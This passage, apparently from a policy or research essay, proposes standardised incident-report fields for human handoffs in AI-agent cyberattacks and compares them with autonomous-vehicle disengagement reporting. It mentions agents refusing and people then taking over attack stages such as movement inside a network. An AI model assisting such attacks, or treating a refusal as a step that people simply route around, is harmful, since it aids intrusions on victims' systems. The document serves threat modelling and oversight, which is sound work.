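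The change replaces a count of all handoffs with a count of those forced by a malfunction. Companies had asked for it, partly to avoid reporting routine events. The new count depends on someone correctly deciding whether a malfunction caused each handoff, and a company that wants a low figure has a reason to classify doubtful cases as precautions.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had earlier used a more direct test. For *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), it simulated what would have happened if the human driver had not taken over, and counted the simulations that ended in contact with another road user. The result depends on how realistic the simulation is. Evaluators could apply the same idea to an agent by letting it continue in a saved copy of a cyber range. This would involve less guesswork, because the range is already a simulation.

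*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that data collected for monitoring often can't support comparisons between systems. An event may not represent the ability in question, and a count of events is hard to interpret without knowing how many chances there were for them to occur. Conditions also differ between systems, and the companies that report the events influence what gets recorded. Reports of AI-enabled attacks have all of these problems. Their counts are especially hard to interpret because nobody knows how many attacks people have attempted with agents, whereas a car company at least knows how many miles its cars have driven.

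### What incident reports could record

Investigators can't rerun a real attack without the person, but they could describe each handoff consistently. These fields would cover the main details missing from published cases, using only broad categories.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Attempts | How many attempts the investigator knows of, including abandoned ones |
| Stage | Survey, break-in, movement inside the network, data theft or money-making |
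| Type of event | Approval gate, takeover, redirection, abandonment or planned transfer |
| Broad cause | Login, strong defences, unfamiliar system, doubtful result, refusal, ban, choice or unknown |
| Who acted next | The same agent, another model, a person or nobody |
| Human time | Under five minutes, five minutes to an hour, over an hour or unknown |
| Skill shown | None needed, general computing, security experience, specialist or unknown |
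| Result | The task succeeded, failed or has an unknown outcome |
| Basis | Observed in records, or inferred, with the type of evidence |
| Missing records | For example, other accounts, other models or work done by hand |

An invented entry might read: "Movement inside the network; takeover; unfamiliar system; a person acted next; five minutes to an hour; security experience; succeeded; observed in session logs; no records from the operator's other accounts." It would give a researcher most of the information needed for a threat model without naming a product, command or weakness, or explaining how the person succeeded.

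Investigators with good records could probably fill in such fields consistently. In Yu and colleagues' study, two experts independently classified the interventions. Their agreement on each intervention's purpose averaged 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed less, at 0.71, on whether the agent then changed course. Both experts had complete logs and screen recordings, which investigators of real attacks rarely have, so many entries would have to include "unknown".

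Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. Handoff records could go into it once investigators had grouped enough cases to hide the details of any single attack. The exact model version, the dates and the technical cause would have to stay in a restricted section, even though researchers need the model version to tell whether a result is out of date.
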